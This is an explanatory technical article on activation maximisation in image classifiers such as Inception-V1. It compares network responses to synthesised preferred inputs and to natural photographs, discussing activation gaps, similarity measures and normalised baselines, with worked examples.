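# Differences between neural responses to natural images and to synthesised preferred inputs in deep networks

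## Preferred inputs and the units they are made for

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying what the parts of a trained neural network respond to. It starts with an image of random noise and changes the pixels in many small steps to make one chosen part of the network respond more strongly. The final image is a synthesised preferred input for that part. Many papers call it a feature visualisation.

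The word "preferred" comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel recorded from a cat's visual cortex while showing it pictures on a screen, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. They could only try the pictures they had, but a researcher working with an artificial network knows every connection and can compute the stimulus instead. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of this technique, opens with Hubel and Wiesel's experiment.

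Researchers mostly want synthesised preferred inputs to help explain what a network does with ordinary photographs. The explanation is only as reliable as the assumption that the network responds to a synthesised image much as it responds to photographs that activate the same part of the network. Researchers can measure whether this assumption holds.

### Inception-V1 and its units

Much of the evidence concerns one network, Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) designed it to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Its input is an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total.

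The first layer applies filters to these numbers. A filter is a small grid of weights, here covering 7 × 7 pixels in all three colours. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products to get one number. It repeats this across the image in steps of two pixels, producing a 112 × 112 map of results. Each map is called a channel, and each place in it is a position. The first layer has 64 filters and therefore 64 channels. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, follows every convolution. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, however large they are.

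Later layers do the same to the channels of the layer before. Most of these layers belong to "Inception modules", which run filters of several sizes side by side and stack the resulting channels. Deeper in the network, the grid shrinks and the number of channels grows. One layer in the middle has 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid, and the last module has 1,024 on a 7 × 7 grid. Each position depends on a patch of the original image, called its receptive field, which also gets larger with depth. At the top, the network averages each of the 1,024 channels over its positions, and 1,000 class units, one for each class, compute weighted sums of those averages. Their outputs, called logits, can be negative, and a final function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities.

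The weights come from training on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, about 1.2 million of which were used for training. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the right class. When one such network was tested on a single crop of each test picture, the right class was missing from its five most probable classes 10.07% of the time.

Here, a unit is one neuron or one channel, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. Training gives each class unit a known role, but channels in the middle of the network have no assigned role, so researchers have to find out afterwards what they respond to. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) chose class units for the main experiment in *Don't trust your eyes* because they knew which photographs should activate those units.

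### Gradient ascent on the pixels

Write $f(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit when the network processes image $x$. Activation maximisation looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x),$$

the image for which $f$ is largest. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the problem this form and added a condition, that the image have a fixed norm (the squares of its pixel values must add up to a fixed total). A first-layer unit shows why some limit is necessary. Before the ReLU its response is a weighted sum of pixel values, so doubling the contrast of a pattern it responds to doubles the weighted sum, and there is no maximum. Once the norm is fixed, the best image is a scaled copy of the filter itself. Deeper units allow no such shortcut, and one has to search:

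1. Fill the image with random pixel values.
2. Run the image through the network and read off $f(x)$.
3. Work backwards through the layers to get the gradient $\partial f/\partial x$, which gives, for each of the 150,528 pixel values, how fast $f$ would rise if that value rose slightly.
4. Change all the pixel values by a small step along the gradient: $x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\partial f/\partial x_t$, where $\epsilon$ is the step size.
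5. Return to step 2, and stop when $f$ reaches a threshold or after a set number of rounds.

Training uses the same backward calculation, except that there the weights change and the images stay put. Here the weights stay put.

Gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum instead of the input that activates the unit most. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each unit and found, to their surprise, that most led to roughly the same pattern. They used small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images, so the result may not carry over to a network like Inception-V1. But in their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues report the same tendency in later work. They consider it a problem because a unit may respond to several quite different things, and repeated runs keep finding the same one.

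### High-frequency noise and the remedies for it

The plain procedure produces unrecognisable images when applied to a large photograph classifier. The survey shows an example from the "bell pepper" class unit of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. The image activates the unit strongly and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but it looks like coloured static to a person.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, attribute the static in synthesised preferred inputs to the gradient, which often has large high-frequency components, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next. Photographs consist mostly of gradual changes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, trace part of the problem to layers that skip or pool pixels, which Inception-V1 has several of. Each such layer leaves a checkerboard pattern in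 the gradient as it passes back through the network. Olah and colleagues add that they do not fully understand the effect. Both papers connect it with adversarial examples, in which the same kind of gradient step changes a photograph too slightly to notice but makes a network label it wrongly.

The oldest remedy is to subtract a penalty and maximise $f(x) - R(x)$ instead of $f(x)$, where $R$ is large for images of an unwanted kind. $R$ may be the sum of the squared pixel values, which limits extreme intensities, or the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Edges are high-frequency too, so a penalty on noise also suppresses them.

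Random transformation shifts, rescales and rotates the image by small random amounts before each step, so only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes keep getting stronger. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. These changes tend to suppress checkerboard patterns that depend on exact alignment with the pixel grid, and favour patterns such as an eye or a patch of fur.

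Another remedy changes what the search adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each. In a Fourier parameterisation, the program adjusts these strengths instead of the pixels, on a scale that makes fine waves change slowly. Olah and colleagues also recombined the three colour values so that they no longer rise and fall together. Every image is still available and has the same value of $f$, so the peaks are unchanged. But the direction of steepest ascent is different, so the search can end on a different peak. They could not tell whether this only speeds up the search or also steers it towards certain images. Their full method ran for 2,560 steps, and *Feature Visualization* did much to make its techniques standard, as they still are.

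Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, had meanwhile gone much further towards realism. They took an image generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers (a code) into a picture resembling those in ImageNet, and searched over codes instead of pixels:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big( f(G(h)) - \lambda \lVert h \rVert \big).$$

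Here $G(h)$ is the picture the generator makes from code $h$, and $\lambda$ was 0.005. The team also clipped each number in the code to a range typical of real photographs. The gradient runs from the unit back through the classifier and the picture to the code, so each step changes the picture as a whole and the search stays within the set of pictures the generator can produce. The results look almost like photographs. They look best when the studied network is CaffeNet, whose features the generator had learned to invert, worse for GoogLeNet, and worse still for ResNet, which is deeper. The team chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how strongly an image drives a unit and how recognisable the image is.

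With a generator, it is also hard to tell whether something in the picture, such as a face, comes from the unit or from the generator's training. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) calls the two impossible to disentangle. It would be too strong, though, to call the generator's pictures pure invention.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune retrained CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels swapped. The generator's pictures then had swapped colours too, so the studied network does influence them.

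Newer methods are designed to produce realistic images without a generator. Some optimise only the phase of the image's Fourier components, some start from a photograph, and others, such as *VITAL* (2025), match the distribution of activations that photographs produce.

### Position, channel or class

"The activation of the unit" can still mean several numbers, and the choice of number changes the synthesised image. A channel $c$ in a layer with a 14 × 14 grid has an activation $a_{c,i,j}(x)$ at each row $i$ and column $j$.

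- **One position:** $f(x) = a_{c,i,j}(x)$. Only pixels in that position's receptive field affect $f$. Plain pixel ascent draws a single pattern there and leaves the rest of the image as noise.
- **The mean of the channel:** $f(x) = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i,j} a_{c,i,j}(x)$. All 196 positions count equally, so the pattern tends to repeat across the whole image. Olah and colleagues made most of their images with a channel objective.
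- **A class unit:** $f(x) = z_k(x)$, the logit of class $k$. The image tends to show the object or recognisable pieces of it, often several times over.

A synthesised image can have a much higher channel mean than a photograph even if no single position responds more strongly. Suppose a photograph contains one dog's ear, which drives 4 of the 196 positions to an activation of 10 and leaves the others at zero. The mean is about 0.2. A synthesised image that covers the whole grid with ears at the same activation has a mean of 10, about fifty times as much.

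For class units, one could maximise the probability instead of the logit, but Zhu and Cangelosi advise against it because the probability also rises when the logits of other classes fall. Maximising the logit has a weakness too. According to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, an image that maximises the "hartebeest" logit is likely to drive the "impala" unit as well, since the two antelopes look alike.

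### Photographs that drive the same unit

The natural counterpart of a synthesised preferred input is the photograph that most activates the unit, out of a large collection run through the network. Researchers commonly look at the top nine. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) does this for neurons in monkey visual cortex, screening 1.2 million ImageNet images with a model that predicts each neuron's response. It first gives all images the same norm within the neuron's receptive field, so that an image cannot rank highest through contrast alone.

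Photographs are useful because they are the kind of input the network has to process, and because a collection of them contains examples at every level of activation, whereas optimisation usually produces only one extreme. But they do not show which part of the picture matters. If a unit responds to a lawn mower on grass, the response may depend on the mower, the grass or both.

Optimisation is meant to separate the features that activate a unit from those that merely appear alongside them. The search selects only for higher activation, so the accompanying features should drop out. Nguyen and colleagues argued in 2016 that if an image synthesised for the lawn mower unit contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. Their image does contain grass, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the generator was trained on ImageNet photographs and may have added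 grass even if the unit does not respond to it.

A captioning network provides a better example. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune synthesised images to make it output "A bird is sitting on a branch" and got branches without birds, which suggested that branches alone were enough to produce the caption. When they edited the bird out of a photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still included a bird, which confirmed it. Without the photograph, they would have known only how the network responds to an unusual kind of image.

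The technique is now used well beyond image classifiers. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) applies it in the usual way, to the filters of a network that counts bacterial colonies. *SALVE* (2025) maximises features extracted by a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a few active components), and *ADAPT* (2026) searches for text that activates such features in a language model. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) use feature visualisation to check whether a direction in a network's activations represents the concept it is labelled with or something that often appears alongside it. They also mention the doubts about synthetic images.

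In neuroscience, *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) uses synthesised images to modulate activity in the human visual system. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a model that predicts brain activity from video to synthesise an image for the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces. Eyes, a nose and a mouth appeared in the image. Its predicted activation was 0.343, against 0.080 for a photograph of a face. Only one photograph was compared, but a fourfold gap is unlikely to be due to the choice of photograph alone. Bladon and Bent decline to conclude that the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

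### Strength, pattern and route

A network's response to a synthesised image can resemble its response to photographs in strength, pattern or route. The strength is similar if the unit's activation falls within its natural range, the span it shows over a stated set of photographs. The response pattern is the activations of all the units in a layer, and it is similar if the units that respond along with the chosen one also respond to the photographs. The route is the set of earlier units and connections that produce the response. Geirhos and colleagues warn against inferring the route from the pattern, because two images can produce similar activations in a late layer by different paths.

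A hypothetical unit, U, shows how the answers can differ. U adds the outputs of two units in the previous layer: A, which responds to the curved edge of an ear, and B, which responds to a fine checkerboard. Two other units in U's layer, V and W, output 0.4 and 0.1 times the same sum.

| | A | B | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating photograph | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Synthesised preferred input | 0 | 30 | 30 | 12 | 3 |

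The synthesised image drives U to 30, three times the most that any photograph achieves. Every activation in U's layer is three times as large for the synthesised image as for the photograph, so the correlation between the two rows is exactly 1. The images drive U by separate routes, the photograph entirely through A and the synthesised image entirely through B.

In a network this small, looking one layer down would reveal the swap, but in a layer of realistic size it might not. Suppose A and B are among 512 units, and the other 510 have no connection to U and keep the same order of activation for both images. Even if A falls from the highest rank to the lowest and B does the reverse, the rank correlation between the two response patterns is still 0.98.

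## How strongly units respond to synthesised inputs and to photographs

Unit U responded three times as strongly to its synthesised image as to any photograph. Researchers have found gaps of this kind in most of the real networks they have tested. The apparent size of the gap depends on the photographs used for comparison and on how the difference is expressed.

### The natural range

A unit's natural range depends on the chosen set of photographs, because adding photographs can only widen it.

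Three measures compare a unit's activation on a synthesised image, $a_{\text{syn}}$, with its activations on a set of photographs. The first is the ratio $a_{\text{syn}}/a_{\text{top}}$, where $a_{\text{top}}$ is the activation on the top-activating photograph. The second is the percentile, which is the share of photographs with a lower activation than the synthesised image. The third is the standardised distance $(a_{\text{syn}}-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations over the whole set.

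Suppose a channel has a mean activation of 0.1 over 50,000 photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its top photograph reaches 2 and its synthesised image reaches 20, a ratio of 10. The synthesised image is at the 100th percentile, but it would also be there if it had reached only 2.1, so percentiles are useful within the natural range but nearly useless beyond it. The synthesised image is 99.5 standard deviations above the mean, but the top photograph is already 9.5 above it. A channel that responds weakly to most photographs and strongly to a few will always have some photographs far out on this scale.

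Ratios of responses are meaningful only if the response scale has a meaningful zero. This is true of activations after a ReLU but not of logits, because adding 10 to all the logits leaves every softmax probability unchanged.

Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, used the ratio, and their example of the "goldfish" class unit in CaffeNet shows how much the number of photographs matters. In a random sample of 10,000 ImageNet images, the unit's highest activation was 30.67. In all 1,431,167 images it was 40.55. The synthesised image reached 72.42, which is 2.4 times the first figure and 1.8 times the second. (With 10 added to every logit, the 1.8 would become 1.6.)

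Across units, the highest activation grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images searched. For the goldfish unit, the two figures imply a rise of about 4.6 for every tenfold increase in the number of images. At that rate, a search would need more than ten trillion photographs to find one that reached 72. Such a long extrapolation from two points is unreliable, but it suggests that the gap is not simply a result of searching too few photographs.

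The variety of the sampled images matters as well as their number. When Xiao and Kreiman sampled images from only ten categories, the highest activations in later layers were clearly lower. They suspect that ten categories contain too few of the complex features that later units respond to.

### The gap in standard and robust networks

Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared Inception-V1's responses to synthesised images and photographs as part of a study of how well people can interpret synthesised images. They took 45 channels from the nine Inception modules, used the method of Olah and colleagues to make ten images that maximised each channel's mean activation, and ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by the same measure. Activations for the synthesised images were almost always about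 ten times as large as those for the photographs. The comparison used more than a hundred photographs from the top of each ranking, so the ratio to the single best one would be somewhat lower, but probably not by much, because activations within that group varied very little compared with the gap between photographs and synthesised images.

Geirhos and colleagues observed what they call a large gap between the activations produced by synthesised inputs and by photographs in ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with shortcut connections that skip over layers. They give no ratio, but they built a manipulation that depends on the gap. They added extra filters to a layer with 512 units and gave these filters a strongly negative bias, set using the highest activation they had recorded on photographs. The extra filters therefore stayed at zero for photographs, and the network's accuracy on the validation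 set did not change. During activation maximisation, the activations rose high enough to switch on the extra filters, which steered the search to nearly the same synthesised image for all 512 units.

Geirhos and colleagues then tried the same manipulation on a robust ResNet-50, trained to keep its output when every pixel value may change by up to 4/255 of the full range. The activations for synthesised images and photographs were closer together in this network, and certain photographs activated some units slightly more than the synthesised image did. A threshold at the photographic maximum would have missed those units, so they based it on the 99th percentile instead. With this threshold, the manipulation reduced accuracy slightly, from 63.924% to 63.784%. Robust training may narrow the gap because it limits how much the output can change for a given change in the image, and activation maximisation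 relies on such changes.

Xiao and Kreiman tested 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks: CaffeNet, a CaffeNet trained on scenes, two deep ResNets, Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. In 26 of the 28 layers, the synthesised images activated units significantly more strongly than the best of the 1.4 million photographs. The exceptions were the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. Their gradient-free method feeds codes to an image generator, keeps the codes whose images activate the unit most, and mutates and recombines them, for 10,000 images in all. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used an earlier version on CaffeNet and obtained a ratio of about 1.4 for the "honeycomb" class unit.

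The ratios of 1.4 and 1.8 for CaffeNet and 10 for Inception-V1 are not enough to conclude that Inception-V1 has a larger gap, because the experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the result. Borowski and colleagues used gradients, searched without a generator, averaged each channel over all its positions and compared with 50,000 photographs. The CaffeNet experiments tested class units, searched without gradients among images a generator could produce, and compared with nearly thirty times as many photographs.

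### Why synthesised images activate units more strongly

Most of what a photograph shows is irrelevant to the unit under study. Gradient ascent can adjust every pixel to increase that unit's response, and the result does not have to look like a photograph.

If this freedom matters, a search restricted to more realistic pictures should reach lower activations. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared BigGAN, which generates realistic pictures of whole objects, with DeePSim, which generates texture-like patterns that seldom look like photographs. DeePSim's images activated units in convolutional networks more strongly in every layer tested, even the final layer, whose units represent objects. This held whether the search used gradients or an evolutionary algorithm. The result fits the explanation, although Wang and Ponce interpret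 it as a sign that these networks favour texture over shape. BigGAN is also worse at reproducing arbitrary photographs, so it excludes some realistic images as well as unrealistic ones.

Repeating a feature also strengthens the response to synthesised images. Images synthesised for the "bell pepper" unit often show several scattered pieces of pepper, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that adding more pieces is an easy way to raise the activation. The effect should be greatest for a channel mean, which averages responses across all positions in the image. Repetition may therefore explain much of the factor of ten that Borowski and colleagues found, since they measured channel means throughout. Measuring the strongest single position for both kinds of image would show how much, but they left images for single neurons to future work. Repetition can also raise the activation of class units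 in Inception-V1, because these units compute weighted sums of channel averages.

Neuroscientists have found a similar but less consistent gap in the visual cortex of macaques. Ponce and colleagues used the firing of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area, to guide the search for preferred images in 46 experiments on six monkeys. The highest responses to synthesised and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the synthesised image produced the stronger response in 24 of them. In one of the few experiments where natural images produced the stronger response, the site responded slightly more (by 3.7% of its maximum rate) to pictures of an animal caretaker in a mask and gown. A monkey can look at only a few thousand photographs, so the highest response to a photograph is easier to exceed than in a network. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, in *Neural Population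 Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, also used images synthesised with a network model of the visual system to drive sites in V4, an intermediate area, above their naturally occurring response levels. Wang and Ponce found that after optimisation, DeePSim's images drove early and intermediate areas more strongly than BigGAN's, as in the networks. They found no significant difference in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, so later visual areas may not share the networks' stronger response to unrealistic images.

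### Class images that the network assigns to another class

A class unit can respond strongly to an image even when the network predicts another class, because the network predicts the class with the highest logit. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer synthesised three images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and counted how often each network assigned them to the intended class. They used the Fourier parameterisation of Olah and colleagues, and MACO, which optimises only the phase of the Fourier components. The last two networks in the table are vision transformers, not convolutional networks.

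| Network | Fourier images recognised | MACO images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.30% | 29.43% |
| DenseNet121 | 15.53% | 9.20% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 60.07% | 66.07% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.30% | 44.33% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.03% | 24.87% |

These images were 224 pixels wide. At 1,024 pixels, the figures for ResNet-50 fell to 3.43% and 2.10%.

The most probable class for a synthesised image is sometimes the intended one or a close relative, while the second most probable is very different. ResNet-50 gave a MACO image for "Maltese dog" a probability of 0.41 of being a silky terrier and 0.20 of being a coral reef. It gave a MACO image for "tiger" a probability of 0.58 of being a tiger, but its second choice was "apiary", at 0.16. For a real photograph of a tiger, the second choice was "tiger cat".

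Rival logits can rise because all the class units draw on the same features. Take two invented features, horns and hide, and two antelopes:

$$z_{\text{hartebeest}} = \text{horns} + \text{hide}, \qquad z_{\text{impala}} = 1.5 \times \text{horns}.$$

Suppose a network's hartebeest logit is the sum of a horn feature and a hide feature, and its impala logit is 1.5 times the horn feature. A photograph of a hartebeest in which each feature has a value of 2 gives a hartebeest logit of 4 and an impala logit of 3, so the network classifies it correctly. If gradient ascent on the hartebeest logit produces horns easily but not hide, it might end with an image that has a horn value of 20 and a hide value of 2. The hartebeest logit is then 22, far higher than for any of the photographs, but the impala logit is 30, so the network classifies the image as an impala.

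To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues recommend maximising the softmax probability $s_k$ of class $k$, or its logarithm. The gradient of the logarithm is

$$\nabla \log s_k = \nabla z_k - \sum_j s_j \nabla z_j,$$

so each step also pushes down the other classes, in proportion to their current probability. In the example, the impala has nearly all the probability, and the gradient with respect to (horns, hide) is close to $(1, 1) - (1.5, 0) = (-0.5, 1)$. The search now removes horns and adds hide. Zhu and Cangelosi's objection still applies, since some of the improvement comes from suppressing the impala. Which objective is better depends on whether one wants to know what activates the unit or what sets its class apart.

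It is uncertain how much of the low recognition in *VITAL* comes from high logits for other classes. Görgün and colleagues attribute it to irrelevant features that mislead the network, but they report probabilities, not logits, so the target logit may not have been especially high. Their results for 90 intermediate units of ResNet-50 give some reason to doubt that it was. On average, the 50 photographs that most activated each unit produced higher activations than the synthesised images did. A randomly chosen Fourier image activated the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph from this group about 31% of the time, and a MACO image about 26% of the time.

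This conflicts with the large gap that Geirhos and colleagues observed in the same architecture, and the settings may be responsible. During optimisation, Görgün and colleagues showed the network enlarged crops that averaged about a quarter of the image in size. If they then tested the network on the whole image, every pattern would have appeared much smaller than during the search. That would explain both the weak responses of intermediate units and some of the misclassified images, but they did not test this. Low recognition is avoidable, since ResNet-50 recognised every image from DeepInversion, a method that combines the class objective with feature statistics of real images.

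### Matching the activation

An image that drives a unit ten times as hard as any photograph will probably also change how other units respond, simply because it is so strong. To separate strength from other differences, one can stop the optimisation early:

1. Record the target unit's activation for its top photograph.
2. Run activation maximisation and check the activation after each step.
3. Keep the image from the step at which the two activations are equal.
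4. Compare the other units' activations for this image and the photograph, in the same layer and in earlier ones.

If the other units now respond alike to both images, the difference seen with the finished image came from its excessive strength; otherwise, the two images differ in some other way. In the example of unit U, stopping at an activation of 10 would leave A at 0 and B at 10. U, V and W would then output 10, 4 and 1, as they do for the photograph. The difference would be visible only in the layer below, where the values of A and B are swapped, so the comparison has to include earlier layers.

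Borowski and colleagues ran only the first three steps of synthesis, which produced images whose activations were indistinguishable from those for the photographs. These images looked no more natural than the finished ones, had much less colour contrast and showed hardly any meaningful features. So a faint pattern that means little to a person is enough to bring a channel to its natural maximum. They compared only the target channel's activation and the appearance of the images, not the responses of other units.

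Geirhos and colleagues trained a small separate network to tell photographs from synthesised images taken at 15 points along each optimisation run, from near the start to the end. It was right 99.49% of the time on a test set of new photographs and images synthesised for units not used in training. They did not select images by activation, but some of the synthesised images probably produced activations within the natural range. However, the small network received only pixels as input, so its success does not show that Inception-V1 responds differently to the two kinds of image when their activations match.

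## Measuring how alike two response patterns are

There are several formulas for comparing how a layer's units respond to a photograph with how they respond to a synthesised image. These formulas can give very different results for the same two images.

### Cosine, Pearson and Spearman

Write $a$ and $b$ for the response patterns of two images in a layer with $n$ units. Their cosine similarity is

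$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

The cosine similarity of two response patterns equals 1 if one pattern is a positive multiple of the other. After a ReLU, no activation is negative, so the similarity equals 0 only if no unit responds to both images. The Pearson correlation is the same formula applied after subtracting each pattern's mean over the units. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the activations' ranks within each pattern, counted from 1 for the weakest.

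Here is an invented layer of four units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Synthesised image | 12 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Photograph, ranks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Synthesised image, ranks | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The cosine similarity is 308/316, or 0.97. The Pearson correlation is 20/28, or 0.71, calculated from the deviations (−2, −1, 0, 3) and (0, −2, −4, 6) from the means of 6 and 12. The Spearman correlation is only 0.20.

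The cosine is high because every unit responds at least moderately to both images, and this common level counts as agreement. The Pearson correlation removes this common level by subtracting the means, and its value then comes mostly from unit 4, which contributes 18 of the 20 in the numerator. In the Spearman correlation, unit 4 counts only as the highest of four ranks, so the reversed order of the other three units matters much more.

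If the image was synthesised for unit 4, that unit's high activation is expected, and one might leave it out of the comparison. Across the other three units, the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both −1, while the cosine similarity is still 0.95.

None of the three measures depends on the overall strength of a response, so halving all the activations for the synthesised image would leave all three values unchanged. This is useful when synthesised images produce activations ten times as high as photographs do, because the response patterns can be compared separately from their strength.

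Geirhos and colleagues chose the Spearman correlation for their main comparison because they wanted to know whether the same units respond, not whether the two sets of activations are linearly related. They also ran the comparison with the other two measures and reached the same conclusion. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which introduces a way of synthesising images from photographs, uses the Pearson correlation.

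### Ties at zero

After a ReLU, many units in a layer can have an activation of exactly zero. Tied units usually each get the average of the ranks they occupy. For example, among ten units, a photograph might drive the first three to 5, 3 and 1, while the synthesised image drives them to 1, 3 and 5. The other seven are at zero for both images, so they occupy ranks 1 to 7 and each gets rank 4.

The Spearman correlation is now 0.93, although the three active units are in reverse order for the two images. The Pearson correlation is 0.41. When most units are silent, the Spearman correlation mainly measures whether the same units are active, and depends little on how strongly each responds.

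Geirhos and colleagues explain their choice in much the same way, starting from a simplified case in which a unit has the value 1 if it belongs to an image's path through the network and 0 if it does not. The correlation is then 0 if two paths overlap only as much as expected by chance, and 1 if they are the same. Suppose each of two images activates 64 of 512 units. Chance would give an overlap of 8 units and a correlation of 0, while an overlap of 36 gives 0.5. But two images with no active units in common correlate at −0.14, which is hard to tell from chance overlap in a noisy average.

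Ties also make ranks sensitive to tiny activations. If 400 of 512 units are at zero, each has rank 200.5. If one of them rises from 0 to 0.001, its rank jumps almost 200 places to 400, even though the change hardly affects the next layer.

Recording the values before the ReLU avoids most ties, and some of the 138 layers and sub-layers that Geirhos and colleagues examined in Inception-V1 hold such values. But the order of the negative values then also affects the similarity score, even though the ReLU erases that order before the next layer.

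### The position problem

*ChannelExplorer* (2025) represents a convolutional layer's activations as a three-dimensional block, with one value for every channel at every position. To get a single list for the whole layer, one can keep every value or average each channel over its positions. The two choices can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose a channel responds to ears and has a 2 × 2 grid. One image has an ear at the top left, so the channel's four values are (8, 0, 0, 0). Another image has the same ear at the bottom right, which gives (0, 0, 0, 8). The cosine similarity is 0 if we keep every position, but averaging over the channel gives 2 for both images, which makes the patterns identical.

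Averaging gives the more sensible answer here if the question is which features the network has found, but it can hide real differences. An image with weak ear-like texture everywhere, (2, 2, 2, 2), has the same average as one with a single clear ear. A face with the eyes below the mouth can have the same channel averages as an ordinary face. Filters in later layers cover several positions at once, so their responses depend on how the features are arranged, and two images with equal averages in one layer may produce different responses in the next.

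Geirhos and colleagues kept every spatial position in the responses they compared. Their largest layer has 802,816 values (64 channels × 112 × 112 positions), and one Spearman correlation over all of them took about a third of a second. Keeping positions also lowers the similarity between photographs of the same class, because one dog may stand on the left and another on the right, for example. Using that lower similarity as the baseline for synthesised images compensates for some of the effect, but perhaps not all of it, since synthesised images often repeat a feature across the whole picture and photographs seldom do.

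A third option is to compare the channel values at only one position. *Feature Accentuation* does this in an experiment with human participants, cropping photographs to the region that a position depends on and measuring the cosine similarity of the channel values there. This avoids the problem of a feature appearing in different places and keeps the fine detail, but it requires choosing a position and ignores the rest of the image. The obvious choice is the position where the unit under study responds most.

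### Normalised similarity

A correlation of 0.27 between a synthesised image and photographs could be high or low, depending on how strongly photographs correlate with one another in that layer. Geirhos and colleagues therefore measured two baselines. The same-class baseline, $s_{\text{same}}$, is the average path similarity between photographs of one class, and the different-class baseline, $s_{\text{different}}$, is the average between photographs of different classes. With $s_{\text{synthetic}}$ for the average between synthesised images and photographs of the class they were made for, the normalised similarity is

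$$\frac{s_{\text{synthetic}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}.$$

The score is 1 if the synthesised images are as similar to photographs of their class as those photographs are to one another. It is 0 if they are only as similar as photographs of unrelated things, and negative if they are less similar than that. This puts layers with very different correlations on one scale, and the layer-by-layer results for Inception-V1 use this score.

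The normalised similarity is unstable when the baselines are close. If a layer has $s_{\text{same}}$ = 0.30, $s_{\text{different}}$ = 0.26 and $s_{\text{synthetic}}$ = 0.27, its normalised similarity is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. An error of 0.01 in $s_{\text{synthetic}}$ would change this to 0 or 0.50. With baselines of 0.60 and 0.20, the same error would change the result by only 0.025.

Errors in the baselines also affect the normalised similarity. In the first layer, a different-class baseline of 0.25 instead of 0.26 would raise the normalised similarity from 0.25 to 0.40.

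Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01. This threshold is lenient, because in a layer that barely passes it, an error of 0.01 in $s_{\text{synthetic}}$ shifts the normalised result by 1, the whole distance between the baselines. They also smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers, which dampens the effect of one unstable layer but spreads some of it to the others. They plotted the raw correlations next to the normalised ones as well, which is a better safeguard.

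*Feature Accentuation* plots the difference $s_{\text{synthetic}} - s_{\text{same}}$ instead. In the example this is −0.03, and an error of 0.01 changes it by only 0.01. But the difference does not show how close the images come to the different-class baseline, which in this layer is only 0.01 lower. The comparison also leaves out every pair of a synthesised image and the photograph it started from, whose trivially high correlation would inflate the average.

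Both baselines depend on class labels. A channel in the middle of the network has no class, so it has no same-class baseline. The natural substitute is a set of photographs that all drive the channel strongly, but they may have little else in common. For its human experiment, *Feature Accentuation* took the thousand photograph crops that most activated a unit and picked the one least similar to the top crop. If such a mixed set gave a low baseline, a synthesised image could easily score well.

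### The same-class baseline is not a ceiling

Geirhos and colleagues describe the same-class baseline as an upper bound, the most similarity that a good synthesised image could be expected to reach. However, a simple model shows that an image can resemble photographs of dogs more than the photographs resemble each other.

Suppose the response pattern of each photograph of a class, after subtracting its mean over the units, is

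$$a_i = m + e_i,$$

where $m$ is a part that all photographs of the class share and $e_i$ is variation peculiar to photograph $i$. Let $V_m$ and $V_e$ be the variances of these two parts over the units of the layer, and suppose that each $e_i$ is uncorrelated with $m$ and with the variation of every other photograph. Two photographs then have only $m$ in common, and their Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{V_m}{V_m + V_e}.$$

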